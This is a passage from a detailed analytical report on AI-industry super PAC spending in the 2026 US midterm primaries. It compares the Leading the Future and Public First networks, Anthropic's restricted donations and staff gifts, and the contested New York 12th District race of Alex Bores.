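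| Perplexity | AI search company | Leading the Future | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **75.85** |

The first four donors account for 99% of the total. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and again on 11 February 2026. The Brockmans gave once, on 12 September 2025, and the second gift they had promised does not appear in the filings.

Citation Needed puts the network's receipts higher, at $80.8 million, probably because it counts a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice.

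### From the lead committee to the ads

Leading the Future raises the money but leaves the campaign advertising to its affiliates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed no independent expenditures by the lead committee as of June 2026. The committee had given Think Big and American Mission $5 million each on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026. Axios reported that it gave them $10 million each in the second quarter. By mid-October Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future, 98% of its income, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

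The two affiliates let the same donors run ads tailored to each party's voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big ad that praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad that promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

A third super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres in mid-October 2026. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, can have received at most about $1 million from Leading the Future in 2025, although NOTUS reported a gift of $5 million. Leading the Future raised $50.3 million that year and had $39.3 million left, and $10 million of the $11 million it paid out went to the two earlier super PACs.

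By early December 2026 the network had made $37.6 million of independent expenditures in 50 races, according to Citation Needed. That is about half of what its donors had given:

| Committee | Independent expenditures ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Think Big | 18.7 |
| American Mission | 16.3 |
| Building the Future | 2.5 |

Of the total, $18.8 million supported Republicans and $10.6 million supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed Alex Bores in New York's 12th District. The largest sum supporting any candidate was $5.2 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, much of it spent late in the campaign. By 26 October the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election, according to a summary of Sledge's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That leaves at most about $30 million for the primaries.

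According to the same summary, the network had $34 million in cash in October. Citation Needed's page shows no money remaining, which is hard to believe because the page also shows the network receiving $43 million more than it spent.

### The $125 million that the filings do not show

In January 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. The super PACs' filings showed about $51 million from outside donors. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, pointed out the gap that spring, but other outlets repeated the $125 million figure as money raised.

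Two details in the announced figures suggest that unpaid pledges, rather than secret gifts to Build American AI, explain the difference.

If the January figures were correct, the network had received $125 million, had $70 million left and had therefore spent $55 million in about four months. Its super PACs still held about $50 million of their $51 million, so they had spent little more than $1 million of that. Build American AI would have had to spend the other $54 million or so by New Year. That would be a remarkable amount for a nonprofit only a few months old, and it is more than the network's super PACs spent on ads for and against candidates in the entire cycle.

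The change between January and April also suggests that the January total probably included some of Andreessen and Horowitz's February money as a pledge. They gave $25 million that month, so a total based on money received should have risen from $125 million to at least $150 million. The network's April figure was "more than $140 million", which would be an unusual way to describe a total that high.

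Large secret gifts to the nonprofit remain possible and may well explain part of the gap. Build American AI has to report its total income to the tax authorities each year, so its return should eventually show how much of the gap it accounts for. Until then, $76 million is the better figure for what outside donors gave to the super PACs. The larger figure served as a Fairshake-style warning to politicians.

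### The main primary bets

The network mostly looked for open Republican seats and for Democrats who were in office or had served before. Relatively few people vote in a House primary, so a few hundred thousand dollars can buy a large share of the advertising. The table lists the main races it spent on outside New York's 12th District. Fuller's race was a special election rather than a party primary.

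| Candidate | Race | $ million | Position in the race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | 1.43 | Open seat | Lost |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | 1.14 | Several rivals | Won |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st | 1.13 | Former House member | Won |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York 15th | 1.12 | Incumbent | Won |
| Joseph Morelle (D) | New York 25th | 0.99 | Incumbent | Won |
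| Jim Kingston (R) | Georgia 1st | 0.96 | Open seat | Won |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | 0.88 | Endorsed by Trump | Won |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | 0.75 | Open seat, crowded field | Won |
| Clay Fuller (R) | Georgia 14th | 0.69 | Special election runoff | Won |
| Andy Barr (R) | Kentucky Senate | 0.68 | Endorsed by Trump | Won |
| Rob Menendez (D) | New Jersey 8th | 0.64 | Incumbent | Won |
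| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19th | 0.58 | Led the first round | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th | 0.51 | Open seat, crowded field | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | 0.51 | Crowded field | Won |
| Houston Gaines (R) | Georgia 10th | 0.26 | Endorsed by Trump | Won |

The sums for Democrats, Fuller, Gaines and the Texas and North Carolina candidates come from Transformer. Those for Kingston, Flint and Barr come from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, and cover spending only up to the spring.

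American Mission also supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana's Senate election. It had spent $467,138 on her when the race went to a runoff, according to Transformer, and $1.2 million by the end of the cycle.

The network's largest known state-level contribution does not appear in federal totals. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican member of Congress, for governor. That is more than twice what the network spent supporting any House candidate. KERA News (2026) describes Florida as a hotspot in the fight over state AI regulation, and a governor can sign or veto the kind of law the network wants Congress to override. In May, the network also endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states. It promised them "awareness campaigns" through Build American AI, which does not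 have to disclose what such campaigns cost.

### How much the win rate means

By early July 2026 the network had supported 28 candidates for Congress, by CNBC's count. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jackson had lost. The network's candidates had won 96% of decided primaries (25 of 26), and the rate is the same if the campaign against Bores is counted as a success (26 of 27).

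By the end of June, the network had spent more than $24 million on primaries. All but the $1.43 million that went to Jackson, or roughly 94% of the total, was on the winning side. By comparison, PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* finds that only 54% of all outside money in the 2026 congressional primaries backed the eventual nominee.

Most of this advantage probably came from the choice of races. The network spent about $3.9 million on six sitting Democrats: Torres, Morelle, Menendez, Jimmy Panetta of California, Valerie Hoyle of Oregon and Yvette Clarke of New York. House members rarely lose primaries, and Hoyle won hers with 78% of the vote. Spending on them may have earned goodwill, but their results are very weak evidence of whether the ads worked.

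Trump's endorsement gave several of the Republicans a similar advantage. Barr beat his main rival 64% to 28%, and Gaines won without a runoff. Trump had also endorsed Flint before the network announced its spending for him, according to Fox News. Trump's endorsements may be why the network had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones by late May, a difference that Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported.

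Timing also helped in Texas. American Mission spent nothing in the first round in Sell's district, where he got 40% of the vote, more than double the share of any rival. It then spent $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff, which he won by 66% to 34%. Jace Yarbrough, another Texas Republican, received about $129,000 from the committee. Both count as wins, but Sell was already a clear favourite when the committee began spending, and Yarbrough became the nominee without a runoff because the runner-up withdrew.

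The outcome was less obvious beforehand in a small group of remaining contests. Gober, Steinmann, Buckhout, Bean and Kingston won theirs, and Jackson lost. McAdams is harder to classify, because he had no incumbent to beat but had served in the House before. With him included, the network's candidates won six of seven such races, at a cost of about $6.4 million. This is still a good record, but seven races are too few to conclude much from, and a consultant could have picked nearly as many winners by choosing the strongest candidate in each field, without buying ads.

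If the money helped any candidate win, it was probably Gober. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him in the primary, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported by The Texas Tribune. A newcomer in a crowded field needs voters to learn his name, and advertising works well for that.

Jackson's problem, by contrast, was that voters already knew him. He was a former House member trying to win back his old seat. The network spent more on him than on any other House candidate it supported. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake also spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, another contender. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, beat them both.

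### What the winners are worth

Even a win that the network caused may not change AI policy much. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI committees were electing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them, not changing anyone's mind. He added that new members have little say over which bills move, and that the effect on policy would depend on which party controlled the House and which committees the newcomers joined. On this view, the network gained some reliable votes for preemption, mostly from Republicans who would probably have voted that way anyway. In a safe Republican seat, the money affects policy only if the candidate who would otherwise have won was less friendly to the industry.

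Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, thinks the larger effect is on politicians who received nothing. They know the industry will probably spend again, so they will at least listen to it and may be afraid of angering it. Fairshake aimed for the same deterrence on cryptocurrency, but it is harder to achieve on AI, partly because voters care more about the subject. Carson told NOTUS in January 2026 that everyone has a view on AI and that the industry could not hope to "co-opt a complacent public". A politician who stands up to an AI company might therefore gain quite a lot of votes.

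The network has also carried out very few of its threats. Fairshake and its allies had attacked several candidates by the end of 2024, but all the money Leading the Future's super PACs spent opposing candidates in 2026 went against Bores. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on what other politicians concluded from his race.

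## Public First and Anthropic: donors, strategy and record in the primaries

Public First built a set of committees similar to Leading the Future's, but for the opposite purpose. Two former members of the House, Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded it in November 2025, about three months after Leading the Future appeared. Both already worked on AI policy. Stewart chaired a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). Carson was president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was quoted opposing the moratorium on state AI laws in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*.

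Leading the Future's money deters a politician mainly if she expects to face it without help. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". He has always conceded that the other side has more money, but argues that he needs less because voters agree with him. Some individual donors reason the same way. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to candidates of both parties, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had an outsized influence on what candidates were willing to say.

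Announcing its first gift in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies that it and the group both wanted:

- transparency rules for frontier AI developers;
- a federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The group also campaigns for safety standards and whistleblower protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. These measures would not stop a company from training a larger model.

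### A nonprofit at the top

Most of the money in Public First's network enters through its nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. In Leading the Future's network, by contrast, the lead super PAC collects the money and reports who gave it. Public First Action pays three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spends on Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which spends on Republican ones. The third, also called Public First, buys no ads and passes its money to the other two.

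The table combines the filings collected in Transformer's *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. It covers receipts through 30 September 2026 and independent expenditures through about 1 December.

| $ million | Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the nonprofit | 1.00 | 15.40 | 7.94 | 24.34 |
| From the Public First super PAC | – | 4.05 | 0.30 | 4.35 |
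| Other receipts | 3.91 | 1.29 | 0.17 | 5.37 |
| Total receipts | 4.91 | 20.74 | 8.41 | 34.06 |
| Independent expenditures | 0 | 18.49 | 7.88 | 26.37 |

Excluding transfers between super PACs, the network's committees raised $29.7 million, just over four-fifths of it from the nonprofit. About $1 million of Jobs and Democracy's "other" receipts does not match any donor on Transformer's list. The committees made $26.4 million in independent expenditures, compared with $37.6 million for Leading the Future.

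Public First Action's own totals are much larger. In June it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic's second gift in July would bring the total to at least $100 million. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and Leading the Future's announced totals are a good reason for caution. If Public First Action's figures are roughly right, less than a quarter of the money had reached the super PACs by the end of September.

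They also complicate the usual description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, the phrase used in Citation Needed's *Public First*. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so three-quarters of the $80 million must have come from other donors, most of them unnamed. Even with the July gift, the company's share of the announced money would be about two-fifths.

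### The company, its staff and its PAC

Money connected with Anthropic reached politics in three ways, each under different rules.

Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. It announced both gifts, although the law did not require it to.

Anthropic staff gave their own money, which carries no restriction. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. A filing in mid-July made the gift public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In June five colleagues added about $2.15 million, nearly all of it within four days: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000), Nicholas Joseph ($250,000) and Adam Jermyn ($5,000). On 12 June, the day after Kravec's gift, the super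 PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which spent about four-fifths of its money on Alex Bores. Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the two party-specific super PACs.

Altogether, Anthropic's employees gave $5.29 million to the committees and candidates listed in Transformer's *Anthropic*. People at rival companies also gave to the network, including one at Google DeepMind who gave $250,000.

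AnthroPAC, Anthropic's corporate PAC, is much smaller. It had raised $403,937 by mid-October. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* lists $198,250 in gifts to 81 candidates, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. Gifts were usually between $1,000 and $3,500. AnthroPAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees for House and Senate races.

AnthroPAC gave mostly to sitting members of Congress, including Chuck Schumer, the Republican whip Tom Emmer and Ted Lieu. It also gave to Rob Menendez and Jimmy Panetta, two Democrats whom Leading the Future supported. It did not give to Bores or the other candidates whom Anthropic's staff funded most heavily. The donations look like ordinary spending on access, and the company badly needed allies in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reports that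 five weeks before Anthropic registered the PAC, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the military's use of its models, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products.

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown separately gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to Shultz (2026) in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz noted that Brown had not given to Republicans before, and that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the administration.

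### Can a donor keep $40 million out of elections?

In February almost everyone thought Anthropic's first $20 million was for campaigns, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) suggested. A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described the network's Democratic super PAC as backed by the company. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned "public education about AI" but no restriction on how the money could be used. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the reports.

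The Transformer article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* made the restriction public in April. Transformer had asked Anthropic whether its gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, and a spokesperson replied that the company had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections. In July, Anthropic (2026) described a wider restriction that keeps both gifts out of federal, state and local races.

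The contractor ban probably explains much of this. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. A contractor may not give to federal candidates, parties or political committees, but it may give to a nonprofit, which may then give to a super PAC. In the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said that earmarking such a gift for the super PAC would still be illegal, but that the FEC tends to ignore it. When penalties do come, they are small. One contractor that gave a super PAC $300,000 was fined $56,000. Even so, a written restriction gives the company a defence if someone complains. The extension to state and local races goes further than the federal ban requires.

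Critics can reply that money is fungible. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from ordinary donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can obey that condition and move all of the ordinary donors' money into elections. Its education and election budgets would each double from $10 million to $20 million, although none of the company's money would go to elections.

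The tax rules strengthen this argument. Lawyers usually interpret them to mean that a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending, and gifts to super PACs generally count as election work. To give its super PACs $24.3 million, Public First Action would therefore have to spend more than that on other things. Anthropic's $40 million would more than cover this requirement. Restricted money can thus raise the legal limit on a group's election spending as well as free up other donors' gifts to pay for it.

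The restriction still has some effect. If Anthropic had given the $40 million to the super PACs instead, the network could have spent more on ads than Leading the Future did. The fungibility argument also depends on Public First Action otherwise cutting its election budget to pay for education, which it may not have done. By its own account, it had raised about $60 million from others by June, more than twice what it passed to the super PACs by the end of September. If that money had no restrictions of its own, it could have paid for all the transfers without Anthropic's donation. In April, Transformer worried that Public First might turn out to be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for campaigns. Public First's super PACs had spent about $3.5 million on campaigns by then, and have spent about $23 million more since.

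A more practical problem is what counts as influencing an election. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call and urge him to stand strong on safeguards. The ads did not tell anyone how to vote, so they may count as education. In July the group announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed safeguards, starting with more than $7 million of advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. It featured Byron Donalds, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. All but Hawley were running for office in 2026, and Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, also had $3 million of support from Leading the Future. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic's money paid for any of these ads, but the restriction on that money would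 probably allow it.

Anthropic can truthfully say that it did not buy campaign ads, but its gifts very likely made the Public First network's campaigns easier to pay for. The gifts also helped before the network spent them. As Transformer pointed out, the belief that a fast-growing company backed Public First made it look like a credible counterweight and may have attracted other donors. Leading the Future's announced $125 million served the same purpose.

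### The record outside Manhattan

By early July the network had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won, according to the CNBC analysis that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted. Its win rate was almost as high as Leading the Future's, but it spent a much larger share of its money on losing candidates. Bores, who lost his primary, accounts for $15.0 million of the $26.4 million in Transformer's totals for the whole cycle, or more than half.

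The table lists the main candidates whom the network supported elsewhere, with Transformer's totals for the cycle. All of them won their party's nomination.

| Candidate | Race | $ million | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th | 1.62 | Incumbent |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | 1.49 | Not in Congress |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah 3rd | 1.00 | Incumbent |
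| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | 0.96 | Not in Congress |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | 0.90 | Not in Congress |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | 0.86 | Not in Congress |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma Senate | 0.81 | House member |
| John Cowan (R) | Georgia (House) | 0.76 | Not in Congress |
| Colin Allred (D) | Texas (House) | 0.40 | Former House member |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | 0.26 | Not in Congress |
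| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | 0.26 | Incumbent |

Foushee received more than Leading the Future spent on any House candidate in the primaries. Foushee, Maloy and Ricketts were all incumbents, so their wins, like those of the incumbents Leading the Future backed, are weak evidence that the ads worked. The money may still have mattered to them, because a legislator who has just received $1.6 million in support has a clear reason to believe Carson's promise.

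De La Cruz's primary win is better evidence that the spending helped, because he was not an incumbent. So are the wins by Marques, Mealer and Singer, although the choice of strong candidates could also explain these wins. All four candidates lost in November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

The network was also more willing than Leading the Future to attack candidates. In Florida's 25th District, Defending Our Values spent $740,265 against Daniel Franzese and $857,426 for Singer. It also spent $98,042 against Briscoe Cain in Texas. Leading the Future's super PACs opposed only Bores.

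Carson told CNBC that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. The tracker, which covers only federal races, shows about 14.

Marsha Blackburn's race is therefore missing from it. Blackburn, a Republican senator who helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, ran for governor of Tennessee with the network's support. She was the leading Republican candidate in July, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026), and was still running in late October, after the August primary. Tom Brown gave her campaign $5,300. Her race is another doubtful test of the network's ads because she was a front-runner with statewide name recognition.

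Public First Action's support for Senator Blackburn is a better test of its policy on preemption. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by her office, describes a bill that would place a duty of care on developers but replace state AI laws with a single federal rulebook. Public First Action opposes preempting state laws only when Congress offers nothing stronger in return, so its support for her is consistent with that position if the federal duty would be strong enough.

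### Candidates whom Anthropic's staff funded directly

Many employees gave directly to candidates, often the $7,000 maximum. Most of this money went to three Democrats who had each sponsored a state AI law. Bores received $263,000. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored California's frontier safety law, received $202,199 for his House campaign in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI act, received $191,863.

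Wiener alone therefore got slightly more from Anthropic's staff than AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates. The staff seem to have rewarded candidates who had already written laws, while the corporate PAC spread its money among those who might vote on future ones. The staff's gifts were also less bipartisan than the company's. All seven candidates in Transformer's list of staff donations were Democrats, including Foushee ($17,500), Allred ($14,000), and two rivals for the Senate nomination in Michigan, Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed. At least three employees gave the maximum to both rivals, which suggests that they cared more about having a sympathetic senator than about which of the two won.

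Wiener and Rutinel won their primaries and then their seats in November. Jobs and Democracy also spent $599,445 against Gabe Evans, Rutinel's Republican opponent. A few dozen $7,000 cheques are unlikely to decide a House race, but they help a campaign hire staff early, and the candidate controls the money and knows who sent it.

### Do the rules favour Anthropic?

Critics have for some time accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in October 2025 that the company was spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Citation Needed's page on the network repeats the charge that the network's policies would benefit Anthropic's business. Campaign Legal Center treats money from Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one effort by a small group of companies to decide how government regulates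 them.

The economic argument is that a rule with a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. If writing safety plans and dealing with inspectors costs $20 million a year, a company valued at close to $1 trillion could easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close.

Anthropic responded to this charge in its February announcement. It wrote that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. If Congress wrote the law that way, the start-up in the example would pay nothing, which answers the simple version of the charge, at least for transparency. But a company just above the threshold would pay roughly the same fixed cost as Anthropic out of a much smaller budget. And if the law defines "most powerful" by the amount of computing used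 in training, the threshold will apply to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone keeps raising it.

Transparency rules would also require very little new work from Anthropic, because it already publishes safety policies and test results. Rivals that publish less would have to publish more. This would give Anthropic a modest competitive advantage, but over companies such as Meta and xAI, which can easily afford to comply. The rules would also remove a disadvantage that companies now face for being careful, and people who care only about safety should want that too.

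The July proposals are harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic now argued that transparency alone was insufficient, and asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The government would probably use that power first on the company with the most capable model, and Anthropic had just held back its own Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Blocking a flagship model for a few months could cost a company far more than any paperwork, and would give competitors time to catch up.

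A sceptic could reasonably reply that Anthropic gives up nothing by asking for expensive rules if Congress is unlikely to pass them soon, and that the state laws it had actually helped to pass were the transparency laws, which cost it least. The sceptic could add that a power to block releases might hit open-weight models hardest, because a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. Many of those models compete with Anthropic's on price. Whether such a power would be regulatory capture or sensible regulation depends on how dangerous the models are, which the two sides dispute.

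Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Critics mention these policies less than the rest of the programme, but they show the company's self-interest most plainly. Both would hold back Chinese rivals, and the second protects Anthropic's product from copying. The national security arguments for these policies are serious, but the policies cost the company almost nothing and could earn it a great deal.

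The other worry is that an advocacy group expecting another $20 million from a company may hesitate to criticise it or to ask for rules it would hate, such as a halt to training. In the autumn of 2025, the Washington Examiner asked Carson and a spokesperson whether Public First would refuse Anthropic's money, and neither would commit to doing so. Opponents have used such connections. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) presented warnings about AI from several organisations as the work of people close to one company.

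There is little evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. Carson opposed the moratorium before Public First existed, and the Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 was very unlikely to be trying to help a competitor. But people who already agreed with Anthropic can still become dependent on it. A fight in which Public First Action demanded something Anthropic opposed would test the group's independence much better than the first gift, which Anthropic made to promote policies both already wanted.

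## The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

New York's 12th Congressional District covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, and it is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary can expect to win the seat. In October 2025 Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assembly member, entered the race to succeed the retiring representative, Jerry Nadler.

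Bores had a computer science degree and had worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, including time at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal government. He said he had quit Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. In the assembly, he was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. By late June 2026, his race was the only one in the country where the two AI networks had fought each other, according to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

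### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's edge in AI. Bores later said the group's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

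The spending made little sense as a way to gain a friendly vote in Congress, because almost any Democrat who won the district would favour regulating AI. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) cites Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, who thought the district was an odd investment for the more Trump-friendly groups because it is so liberal.

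The choice makes more sense as a warning. Molly White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would probably have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side would use its victory to threaten other candidates. Bores was also a convenient target because Leading the Future could expect him to lose whether or not its ads worked. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved.

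However, an attack by AI billionaires can help a candidate in a Manhattan Democratic primary. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, argued in a press release the same day that the attacks strengthened Bores's reputation on AI safety. Bores made the same argument, telling reporters that if the donors were afraid of a regulator who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves", according to Common Dreams.

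Bores's campaign then used the attacks to raise money. Explaining a February fundraiser in San Francisco, his spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him, according to City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine. Bores had raised about $2.9 million by then. California supplied $970,000, more than any other state, and only 12% of his donations came from the district, according to Legis1. City & State linked this pattern to his career in technology and his support among effective altruists. On their forum, the post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* compared Leading the Future to a great power that throws a small country against the wall to show the world it is serious.

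Employees of AI companies other than Anthropic also gave to his campaign. By early June, Google's staff had given $73,800 and OpenAI's $57,500, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, and employees of Microsoft and Meta had given smaller sums. Some OpenAI employees were thus supporting a candidate while their company's president funded efforts to defeat him.

### How the spending grew

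Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, began running attack ads in December 2025. Bores's campaign bought no advertising until 11 May, according to AIChief's *AI tried to bury him now everyone knows his name*, which retells a report in The Verge. Outside groups advertised for him in the meantime. Bloomberg reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC, Think Big's counterpart in the Public First network, entered the race on 19 February with $450,000. Think Big had spent $1.1 million by then.

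| Date (2026) | Against Bores ($ million) | For Bores ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Early March | 1.95 | 0.6 |
| 4 June | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Final | 8.2 | about 18 to 20 |

Most of the money came very late. Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.9 million supporting Bores by 10 June, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). In the remaining two weeks it spent at least another $9 million, more than Think Big spent in the whole race. It bought television, digital and newspaper ads, digital billboards and a billboard on a truck. Primary voters in one part of Manhattan can take in only so much advertising, so the last few million dollars probably had less effect than the first few.

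Three other groups supported Bores:

- You Can Push Back was a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, who pledged about $3.5 million.
- Dream NYC had spent $1.67 million by 11 June, according to a filing with the FEC (2026). Of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March, $290,000 came from one Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, and $100,000 from an employee of the trading firm Jane Street, as Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026) shows.
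- Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000 in the last week.

Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Leading the Future's attack thus brought Bores a large donor from outside the Public First network.

### Why the totals differ

Everyone agrees on the spending against Bores. Transformer puts it at $8.16 million, all of it from Think Big.

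Figures for spending on his behalf vary, partly because they cover different groups. Totals for all the groups that supported him range from $18 million, which City & State took from a Politico tally, to $19.4 million, reported by The Verge Today. Figures of $13 million to $15 million cover only the Public First network, meaning Jobs and Democracy.

Transformer and Sledge still differ by about $1.9 million on how much Jobs and Democracy spent on the race. Transformer lists $15.03 million. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million, and subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million for Jobs and Democracy.

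Duplicate entries may explain the gap. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists six digital ad purchases by Jobs and Democracy of exactly $294,142 each between 15 and 17 June, and five of exactly $114,285 each on 16 June. Some of these may be separate purchases at the same price. But a purchase can easily appear twice in a database if the committee reports it and later files a corrected report. Removing every exact repeat from those three days would cut the total by about $2.5 million, more than enough to close the gap.

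The committee's bank balance also supports the lower figure. Jobs and Democracy had about $1 million at the end of March, according to Axios. Over the next three months it received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action, and it had $1.3 million left at the end of June, Axios later reported. Leaving aside small donors, it therefore paid out about $13 million for all purposes that quarter. It may have spent $15 million on Bores, but only if it paid some of the June bills later, so about $13 million is the better estimate.

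### The messages on each side

An early Think Big ad warned that state laws like the RAISE Act would "crush innovation". According to Duong, other ads tied Bores to Palantir's work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. The charge was strange because Think Big's network had taken money from the firm of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. But it was well chosen for Manhattan Democrats, who are much more likely to be angry about deportations than about a patchwork of state rules.

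Leading the Future also argued that Bores was the one candidate whom AI money had bought. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Although Leading the Future had started the spending, Bores's rivals used its complaint against him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Others suggested that Bores would owe favours to Anthropic, or to the crypto industry because of Larsen.

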